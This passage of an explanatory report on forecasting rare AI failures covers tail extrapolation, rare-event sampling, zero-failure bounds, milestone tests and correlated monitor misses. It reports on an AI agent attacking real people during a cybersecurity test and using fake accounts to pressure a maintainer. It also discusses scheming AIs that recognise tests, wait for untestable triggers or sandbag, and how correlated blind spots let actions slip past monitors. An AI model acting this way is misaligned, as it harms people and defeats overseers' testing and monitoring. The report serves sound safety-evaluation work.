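2. Turn each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores. The *i*th highest is an estimate of the score that a share *i*/*m* of all queries would reach. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line, log(share) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative.
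4. Set the share to 1/*n* to find the score that one query in *n* would reach, which is ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.
5. Turn that score back into a probability, *p* = exp(−*e*⁻ᵠ), where φ stands for the score from step 4.

The score has no upper limit, so the developer can extend the line as far as they like without predicting a probability above one. A *p* of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has a score of −1.5, 50% has 0.4 and 99% has 4.6. A straight line means that the scores have an exponential tail, which belongs to the Gumbel family.

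In terms of *p*, the line means that log *p* shrinks by the same factor whenever *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the one-in-100 query has a *p* of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has a *p* of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by another third at each further step:

| One query in | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
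| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

Anthropic uses the line to forecast three measures of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. For 100,000 queries, the forecast in the example is 1.7%.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 51,000 exceeds 1%.
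- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of *n* queries once, or 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

In the example, the aggregate risk across 100,000 queries is about 12%, even though the worst single query has only a 1.7% chance of producing the behaviour. Most of the risk comes from the many slightly less dangerous queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

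In the main experiments, Anthropic had a model write 100,000 queries requesting each of 19 kinds of dangerous technical information. It then used tests of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, it fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, which amounts to assuming that the elicitation probabilities follow a kind of log-normal distribution.

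The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates matter because they give developers false confidence. The log-normal method mostly describes ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the worst ones.

| Average error, in powers of ten | Straight line | Log-normal |
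|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from tests of 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that such errors make no practical difference, as with a risk of 10⁻²⁰ forecast as 10⁻²⁴. Measured as plain differences in probability, the average errors were below two percentage points.

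In experiments closer to the concerns of AI control, Anthropic wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For questions where no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, forecasts of that answer's highest probability in deployment were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the log-normal method. The improvement is modest, and a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

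The ten highest scores also cover only a factor of ten in rarity, from one query in *m*/10 to one in *m*. The experiments extended the line by up to about a thousandfold. Anthropic expects forecasts for billions of queries to need only slightly more extrapolation, but going from a thousand queries to a billion means extending the line a millionfold. A small bend in the tail could cause a much larger forecasting error over that distance.

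### Why the forecasts usually come out too high

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the method. The first is that the tail becomes straight once the scores are high enough. Exponential tails meet this condition exactly, but normal tails keep bending downwards, Pareto tails bend upwards, and bounded tails end. The second assumption is that the test is large enough to reach the straight part of the tail and to include the kinds of failure that will matter in deployment.

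Schwarzer and Niekum then split the forecast error into parts:

forecast − actual highest score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term comes from chance variation among the top scores. It is positive on average for practically any test a developer would choose, even if the tail is perfectly exponential. Suppose the tail thins by a factor of *e* for every unit of score. The highest score in a sample is on average one unit above the second highest, but the method plots them as if the gap should be log 2, or about 0.69. Because the top scores are more spread out than they should be for their ranks, the line is too flat, and a flatter line predicts higher scores farther out.

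The curvature term makes the overestimate larger when the tail is thinner than an exponential and partly cancels it when the tail is heavier. The remainder is usually small, but not for Pareto or bounded tails.

The dangerous term is occupancy, which applies when a rare group of especially risky queries is absent from the test but present in deployment. Suppose such a group makes up 0.15% of queries, as in one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments. A test of 100 queries has an 86% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 2,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the test misses the group, the line describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low. The developer could not tell this from the test scores, since the ordinary queries alone may have a straight tail.

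Schwarzer and Niekum checked several measures, including toxicity and answer length, on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The shape of the tails differed greatly from one measure to another and between test sizes. Developers could have corrected for the shape if it had been roughly the same throughout.

### Training a model to fail predictably

To make forecasts more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model rather than the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a pool of cases at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

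On its own, this training often made models more predictable by making them worse. In one example, a model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the method predicted that the worst prompt would have a 35% chance of extracting the password, but the true chance was 93%. After training, the predicted and true chances were both about 98%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked the parts of each training update that would raise a case's risk.

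With this restriction, they ran two experiments. The first used the password game with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and a mixture of moderately difficult prompts and a few highly effective ones. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the squared error of the worst-case forecast fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 20 when the model was trained directly to leak less. Both kinds of training cut the worst prompt's chance of success by about 40 orders of magnitude, but direct training changed the model's ordinary behaviour over a hundred times as much.

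In the second experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. Most grids had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. Schwarzer and Niekum measured risk by the agent's *regret*, the gap between its expected result and the best possible one. Their training reduced the worst regret 3.5-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for direct training. Both methods improved the forecast roughly 14-fold. A simple correction to the forecasts raised the improvement to 52-fold for their method and 26-fold for direct training.

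These results are encouraging, but in both experiments the researchers put the rare failures into the training pool themselves. The method has not yet been shown to work on rare failures that arise naturally, and it seems unlikely to help much with a kind of failure that isn't in the pool.

### Measuring the risk of a single query

The forecasts need good estimates of *p*, which take many samples to get when *p* is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a few samples can miss. They tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose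 from 0.3% to 18%.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, sample from that, and correct for the difference. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the real model gives answer *x*, let *U*(*x*) be the probability that the unsafe version does, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Then:

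chance of a harmful answer from the real model = average of *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*U*(*x*), over answers from the unsafe version

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives one 20% of the time. In the simplest case, every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, so each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. Together they count as 0.05 harmful answers, and dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000, the real model's rate. Five hundred samples from the real model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

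On their benchmarks, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Their method requires access to the model's weights and uses another model to judge which answers are harmful, so the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes a method that works without the weights. It expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones, just as a one-in-a-million event can consist of six one-in-ten steps in a row.

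In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) tilt the original model's probabilities instead of building an unsafe model. They multiply each text's probability by *e* to the power −λ*f*, where *f* measures some property of the text and λ sets the direction and strength of the tilt. They then combine samples from several tilts, using weights to undo the tilting. In one test, they looked for unusually hard-to-read text from a small model trained on children's stories. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generated texts were enough to study properties found in about one in a hundred trillion texts. Ordinary sampling of 8 million texts would have had less than a one-in-ten-million chance of finding even one such text.

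Reading difficulty suits this approach because it comes in degrees, so the sampler can move gradually towards harder text. A catastrophe may have no such scale. Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that importance sampling needs the altered distribution to cover every kind of failure, but building one that does may require the knowledge the tester is looking for. If a model can cause harm in two ways and the unsafe version shows only one, the estimate will usually leave out the other.

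Estimates can disagree even when the answer is easy to check. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), direct sampling estimated the chance of one rare output at about 9 in 100,000. A method called twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave an average estimate of about 15 in 100,000 and returned zero in 7.5% of runs.

### Estimating risk without a failing input

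If failing inputs are rare enough, no search will find one. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating their probability from the structure of the model, which doesn't require observing a failure. Suppose a model acts catastrophically only when 20 internal features are all strong at once. If each feature is strong for one input in 100, and the features are independent, the chance of a catastrophic action on a given input is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

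The simplest version starts with a description of the likely inputs and estimates the model's internal activity after each layer in turn. The last layer is a detector that classifies the resulting action as catastrophic or not, so the final estimate includes the probability of a catastrophe.

The Alignment Research Center regards this version as fundamentally flawed, partly because it doesn't track where information came from. Suppose a network performs a complicated calculation with a yes-or-no result, repeats it, and checks whether the two results match. They always match, but an estimate that ignores the connection between them treats them as two coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%. The 10⁻⁴⁰ estimate in the example could be wrong by an enormous factor for the same reason if the 20 features tend to be strong together.

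In 2024 the researchers had not yet beaten importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares newer versions of both approaches on small language models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that produce the output often found none and gave an estimate of zero. One method based on internal activity splits each input's activity into two parts and recombines them across inputs, so 1,000 inputs yield a million combinations. It treats the two parts as independent, which they aren't, and tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

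Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the rare event through a series of easier levels. It was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the method that overestimates could do better when underestimates counted as much worse. A developer may reasonably prefer an overestimate for a failure that must never happen.

The strongest result so far for estimating without samples is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), also from the Alignment Research Center. The paper studies simple neural networks with random weights. Its method tracks the averages of the network's internal activity, how parts of that activity vary together, and some finer details of its distribution. Using about as much computing as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method estimated the probabilities of events as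 rare as one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. With the same budget, ordinary sampling does worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695.

The guarantees apply only to random networks, though, which haven't been trained. Wu and colleagues expect that extending them to trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights. If that works, developers could estimate the probability of a dangerous event without observing it, and so could train a model to avoid the event even if it never occurred during training.

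### When an adversary chooses the inputs

Anthropic's forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Anthropic did not study what happens when the distribution changes or when adversaries adapt their queries to the model.

The developer can allow for some changes between test and use by extending the line further. If no query is more than *C* times as common in use as in the test, the share of queries above any given elicitation probability can grow at most *C* times. The risk from *n* queries in use is then no higher than the risk from *C* × *n* queries like those in the test. In the earlier example, the forecast for 10,000 queries was 0.2%. If *C* is 100, it rises to at most 6.5%, the forecast for a million queries like those in the test.

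But an adversary may use a query that the test would never have produced, and then no *C* is large enough. Finding such a query may not take much ingenuity. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests 25 times each without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the most effective rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Their forecasts for unseen queries were accurate, but they had split the rewordings at random, so the test set probably contained similar versions of most of the queries they were forecasting.

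An adversary can also reuse an effective query. The most effective of 100,000 queries in the example has only a 1.7% chance of working each time, but an adversary who finds it and sends it 100 times has about an 81% chance of at least one success.

A forecast is still useful against an adversary whose method the developer can imitate. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team as a process that produces inputs and estimating how likely it is to find a failure, even if it has not found one yet. A developer could test 1,000 inputs from a red team and forecast the worst result from a million. The forecast would cover attackers who use the same methods with a thousand times the effort, but not attackers with better methods.

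A scheming AI may itself choose which inputs lead to harm. The Alignment Research Center describes one case that tail estimates could catch, in which an AI misbehaves at random, too rarely to show up in training but often enough that it eventually happens in deployment. Even an AI that tries to misbehave only outside tests would probably occasionally mistake a test for real use, and a sensitive enough estimate could detect those mistakes.

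Failures are harder to forecast when an AI waits for an input the testers can't produce, such as the solution to a mathematical puzzle that it expects someone to solve later. Every test query could then have an elicitation probability of practically zero, and testers would learn nothing about the attack from the ten highest scores. The Alignment Research Center hopes to build estimates that use all the information the AI has about its future inputs, but doesn't have a method yet.

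Developers can at least update their forecasts during deployment. Anthropic suggests measuring elicitation probabilities on real queries and refitting the line as new measurements come in. This would detect gradual changes in how people use a model, and perhaps an attacker's early, unsuccessful attempts, but it would not help against an attacker whose first unusual query succeeds.

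## What a record without failures can prove

Forecasting from the tail requires a measured elicitation probability for each query. Operators often know much less, perhaps only that a protocol has faced *n* attempts and none has succeeded. That record still puts an upper limit on the hazard, but a weaker one than many people expect.

### The 3/*n* limit

Call each attempt in a test a trial, and let *p* be the chance that the protocol fails at any one of them. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* makes a clean record unlikely, so we can rule out every *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The largest value left satisfies

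(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. So *np* is about 3, and:

upper limit on *p*, at 95% confidence ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes n trials without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, or 99% confident that it is below about 4.6/n. For a thousand trials, these limits are about 0.3% and 0.46%. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* gives the example of a system that handles 4,602 test demands without failing, which supports 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands.

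The 95% means that if *p* were above 3/*n*, at least 95% of such tests would show one or more failures. It doesn't mean that *p* has a 95% chance of being below 3/*n*, because that chance also depends on what we had reason to believe about *p* before the test.

A clean record puts a much weaker limit on the total risk over a long period of use. If *p* really were 3/*n*, the protocol would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next *n* attempts. To be 95% confident that the total risk over *m* future attempts is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 × *m* clean trials. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an example, a maximum total risk of 0.1% over a million attempts, which would require about three billion clean trials.

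Bishop and colleagues point out that such figures assume that the tester recognises every failure and that the trials represent real use. If the tester detects only a share *q* of the failures, the limit rises to 3/(*qn*). With a monitor that detects one failure in five, a thousand clean trials give a limit of 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

What counts as a trial also matters. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would undermine safety research when used as coding assistants, and found no confirmed sabotage. But two of the models frequently refused safety-related tasks, and a refusal gives little evidence of whether the model would have sabotaged the work.

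A very large set of records can mislead for the same reasons. In 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no way to reach an outside system, and nobody knows what share of incidents the search would have caught, so they shouldn't be counted as 481 million clean trials.

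### An even bet on surviving as long again

Operators usually want to know how long a system will keep working, given how long it has worked so far. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answer this with Bayes' theorem. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the probability of no failures in time *t* is exp(−λ*t*). To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they give every possible rate equal weight.

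After a time *t*₀ without failure, each rate's weight is proportional to the chance that it would have produced such a period, exp(−λ*t*₀). Multiplying by *t*₀ makes the weights add up to one. The chance of surviving a further time *t* is then the weighted average of exp(−λ*t*):

integral of exp(−λ*t*) × *t*₀ exp(−λ*t*₀), over all positive λ = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a protocol that has worked for a year has an even chance of working for another year. It has a 10% chance of working for nine more. To have a 99% chance of getting through the next year, it would need to have already worked for 99 years. The implied hazard is one divided by the total time survived. Like the 1%/*t* hazard, it falls too slowly to prevent eventual failure.

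Giving every rate equal weight is a pessimistic way to express ignorance. Rates have no upper limit, so nearly all the weight starts on systems that fail almost at once. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is rather unrealistic. Their general formula is

chance of surviving a further time *t* = [(*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)]ᵃ

where *a* and *b* describe the observer's prior belief, roughly as if the observer had already seen *a* failures in a time *b*. Equal weights correspond to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. With *a* = ½ instead, the chance of surviving as long again is 71%. That is a real difference, but it doesn't help much when the required reliability is thousands of times beyond what anyone has tested.

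### What prior belief has to supply

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer might conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours, or 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini work out what the observer must have believed before the test to reach this conclusion. In one of their examples, the observer starts out 46% confident that the system will last a million hours and the test raises this to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence was held before the test.

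Small doubts can also dominate the risk. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands, but can't say how often it fails if that belief is wrong. In the worst case, it would then always fail, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be slightly above 1%, about twenty times the expert's figure. Just 50 demands without a failure bring the worst-case chance down to about one in 1,700, because a system that often fails would probably have failed by then. A short test can therefore be very useful for detecting faults that cause frequent failures, even though it provides little evidence about rare ones.

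A strong prior belief that a model will meet its safety target needs evidence, and a developer's track record is often too short to provide it. Under a similar assumption of ignorance, if *n* earlier models all met their safety target, the next one has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of doing so. After five safe models, that is 6/7, or 86%. Even this figure assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if it is much more capable.

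Mechanical engineers can often get stronger evidence from a few tests. If a beam holds twice its intended load, it will almost certainly hold the intended load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such scale of stress. Its failures come from particular combinations of events, and a program that passes a difficult case may still fail one that looks easier. The same seems true of AI models.

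### Tests that would take a million years

Aviation has long demanded reliability far beyond what a test can show. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, take a system that may fail with a chance of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system runs for ten billion hours before it fails. The time a tester should expect to wait for the first failure depends on how many copies run at once:

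| Copies running at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also too few for a good estimate. To distinguish this system reliably from one ten times worse, testers would need about three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies. A test with no failures would take just as long, since by the 3/*n* rule it would have to run for 30 billion hours.

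Butler and Finelli also reject estimating a system's reliability by writing several versions of a program, measuring how often each fails, and multiplying the chances together. This works only if the versions fail independently, and testing whether they are independent enough is as hard as testing the whole system. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and engineers would think the system a thousand times safer than it was.

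None of this means that extreme reliability is impossible. A program may have it, but nobody can know from a test of practical length.

The number of hours needed is less of an obstacle for AI, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, but even a billion trials could be poor evidence if the simulation is unrealistic. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up is trustworthy and whether it recognises every failure.

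Sometimes it is better to reduce how much proof is needed. The designers of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, wanted its software-based protection system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could claim greater reliability for a simpler backup system. Later tests supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence. AI developers could similarly limit what an AI can access, so that safety no longer requires a miss rate too small to measure.

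### What a failed attempt erases

A dangerous task may take several steps, and testers may never see an AI complete all of them. They can instead divide the task into milestones and test the AI on each one from a prepared state. If it never passes, the result is a clean sheet. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* how many of these failed tries would show that an AI is unlikely to complete the whole task even once in many attempts.

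The answer depends on what the AI loses when it fails. At one extreme, each failure sends it back to the beginning. At the other, it keeps every milestone it has passed. Let *k* be the number of milestones, *p* the chance of passing one on a single try, and *B* the number of tries in the campaign, counting each try at a single milestone. When the risks are small and *B* is large, the chance of completing the task is approximately:

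- *Bp*ᵏ if failures erase all progress
- (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*! if the AI keeps its progress, where *k*! is 1 × 2 × … × *k*

With three milestones, a 1% chance at each and ten tries, the first formula gives 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000. The second gives 0.1³/6, or about 1 in 6,000. Both formulas somewhat overestimate the chances for a campaign this short. The exact values are about 1 in 126,000 and 1 in 8,800.

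An AI that loses its progress has to pass all three milestones in a row, and there are only eight places among ten tries where a run of three can fall. An AI that keeps its progress can use any three of the ten, and there are 120 ways to choose them. The gap widens quickly as the campaign gets longer:

| Tries | Completes the task if failures erase progress | Completes the task if it keeps progress |
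|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0008% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The same record without failures can therefore support very different claims. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two of Google's Gemini models each failed all ten unguided tries at each of four milestones. If the chance of passing were the same at every milestone, it could be as high as 8.8% and a model would still fail all 40 tries 2.5% of the time. At that rate, the chance of passing four times in a row is about 1 in 16,600. Such a run could start at 166 points in a campaign of 169 tries, so the chance of at least one is about 1%.

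If failures erase the AI's progress, the record supports a risk of at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence, for campaigns of up to 169 tries. A computer-assisted proof raises this limit to 185 tries. If the AI keeps its progress, the limit is only ten tries.

For a campaign of a million tries at four milestones and a target risk of one in 10,000, about 1,200 clean tests are enough if each failed try erases the AI's progress, but about 16 million are needed if the AI keeps it. Operators could make their tests more informative by wiping an agent's files, memory and access after every failure. The agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated through a message board, so one agent's progress could survive another's failure.

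These guarantees require that the AI never has a better chance of passing a milestone in real use than it had in the tests, whatever has happened before. This can't be checked from the tests. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of knowing a trick that gets it past every milestone, and otherwise always fails. Separate tests would put its chance at each milestone at 1%, which suggests a one-in-a-million chance of passing three in a row, but the real chance is 1%. The guarantees would also fail if the AI learned from its failures or found a route around a milestone.

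### When the AI can recognise a test

The calculation so far assumes that the AI is as likely to misbehave in a trial as in real use. But a scheming AI may behave well whenever it suspects a test, in which case only the trials it mistakes for real use are evidence of how it behaves there. If it recognises 99% of tests, 3,000 clean trials include only about 30 that it took to be real. The upper limit on how often it attacks in real use is then about 10%, instead of 0.1%. The testers probably wouldn't know that the limit was so high, because they can't see which trials fooled the AI.

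The effect on belief is just as large. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI is scheming, and that a schemer attacks in 1% of the trials it believes are real. If a schemer can't recognise tests, 300 clean trials reduce the chance that the AI is scheming from 10% to about 0.5%. If a schemer recognises 99% of tests, the same record reduces it only to 9.7%. The 50 clean demands removed most of the expert's doubt because a very bad system would have failed them, but a schemer that recognises tests could be very bad and still pass.

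As with forecasts from the tail, none of the trials count if the AI is waiting for an opportunity that no test contains.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, shows how hard it can be to interpret behaviour in a test. In July 2026, AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI reported no real-world harm. At Mythos 5's rate of nine in 43, a test of ten runs would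 have had about a 10% chance of finding no unsanctioned action.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate.

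The replays make it hard to dismiss the attacks as the behaviour of a model that thought nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's tests, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The attack rate alone can't settle this. A model that attacks 2% of the time everywhere would have the same attack rate in tests as one that recognises 90% of tests, behaves in those, and attacks 20% of the time otherwise. In real use, the second model would attack ten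 times as often as the first.

Researchers could compare the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. This would help, but a model may suspect a test without saying so, and the replays show that its stated reasons can be a poor guide to what it does.

### A low risk that reviewers could not confirm

METR faced these difficulties when it examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR published its findings in October 2026 as *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the risk report also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons.

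METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. In the terms METR had used earlier in the year, it was reassured mostly by the models' lack of means, and was much less confident about motive and opportunity.

Limited capability is a good reason for reassurance while it lasts, because an AI that can't carry out a catastrophic plan won't do so even if it recognises every test. But a model could deliberately do badly on capability tests, and developers have to make the argument again for each more capable model.

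METR could not rule out misalignment itself. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Such a review is reassuring only to the extent that the reviewers would have reached a different verdict if the risk had been high. Suppose the risk has a 10% chance of being high, and reviewers call a low risk low 95% of the time. If they would mistake a high risk for a low one only 10% of the time, a verdict of "low" reduces the chance of high risk to about 1%. If they would make that mistake 80% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%. METR's doubts about its own methods suggest that, for misalignment, the error rate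 may be closer to 80% than to 10%. Its judgement about capabilities probably deserves more weight.

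## How shared causes change the odds for both sides

One cause can affect many attempts or safeguards at once. A thousand attempts may rely on the same trick, and two monitors may read the same incomplete log. Most of the calculations so far leave this out and treat attempts and safeguards as if each failed independently.

An AI gets past all the safeguards more often if shared causes tend to make them fail together. But shared causes help the operators if they tend to make attempts succeed together, because long runs without any success then become more likely.

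### Attempts that succeed or fail together

If a thousand attempts are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If they are perfectly correlated, one condition decides them all, and that chance falls to 0.1%. But if one succeeds, all thousand do, so the average number of successes is one in both cases.

| How the 1,000 attempts are related | Chance of at least one success |
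|---|---|
| All share one outcome | 0.1% |
| Ten independent groups of 100, each sharing one outcome | 1.0% |
| All independent | 63% |
| Guesses at a three-digit code, without repeats | 100% |

Different guesses at a code are negatively correlated, because if one is right, the others must be wrong. With 1,000 possible codes, each guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, but an AI that never repeats a guess will find the code by the thousandth. An AI that remembers what it has tried is therefore more likely to succeed than the formula for independent attempts predicts, even if it has no idea which guess is best.

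The operators benefit from positive correlation only if the success rate stays the same. A new weakness that every attempt can exploit makes the attempts more correlated, but it also raises the success rate, so the operators are worse off.

Correlation also makes a record without failures less informative. If trials come in groups of 100 that share one outcome, a thousand trials without a failure provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then about 26%, instead of the 0.3% it would be if all thousand were independent.

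For an AI that has to stay hidden, correlation between steps is an advantage, as with a monitor that has a blind spot.

### When two monitors miss the same action

Suppose two monitors inspect every action, and a harmful action succeeds only if both miss it. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their miss rates. Each monitor scores 1 when it misses a harmful action and 0 when it catches one.

The covariance of the two scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product is 1 only when both monitors miss, so the covariance is the chance that both miss, minus *p*₁*p*₂. The correlation coefficient, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √[*p*(1 − *p*)]. Therefore:

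chance that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The first term is the chance that both monitors would miss an action if their misses were independent. With miss rates of 1% and a ρ of 0.1, the first term is 0.01% and the second is 0.1 × 0.99%, or 0.099%. Both monitors therefore miss the same action about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

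| Miss rate of each monitor | Both miss, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Compared with independent misses, a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 only about doubles the joint miss rate of two poor monitors, but it multiplies the joint rate by about 100 when each monitor has a miss rate of 0.1%. If a developer cuts both miss rates from 1% to 0.1%, the joint rate would fall a hundredfold if the misses were independent, but it falls only about elevenfold if ρ stays at 0.1.

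When two monitors have different miss rates, even a moderate ρ can mean that the weaker one adds no protection. If one monitor misses 1% of harmful actions and the other misses 10%, ρ can't exceed about 0.3. At that value, the weaker monitor misses everything that the better one misses.

Negative correlation between monitors' misses would help, but it can't lower the joint miss rate by much when misses are rare. For two monitors with miss rates of 1%, it can at best lower the joint rate from 0.01%, the rate if misses are independent, to zero, while positive correlation can raise it to 1%.

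*Modelling software design diversity* (2001) gives the probability that two programs both fail as the product of their failure rates plus a covariance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini stress that engineers have to measure the dependence rather than assume a value for it.

### The beta factor

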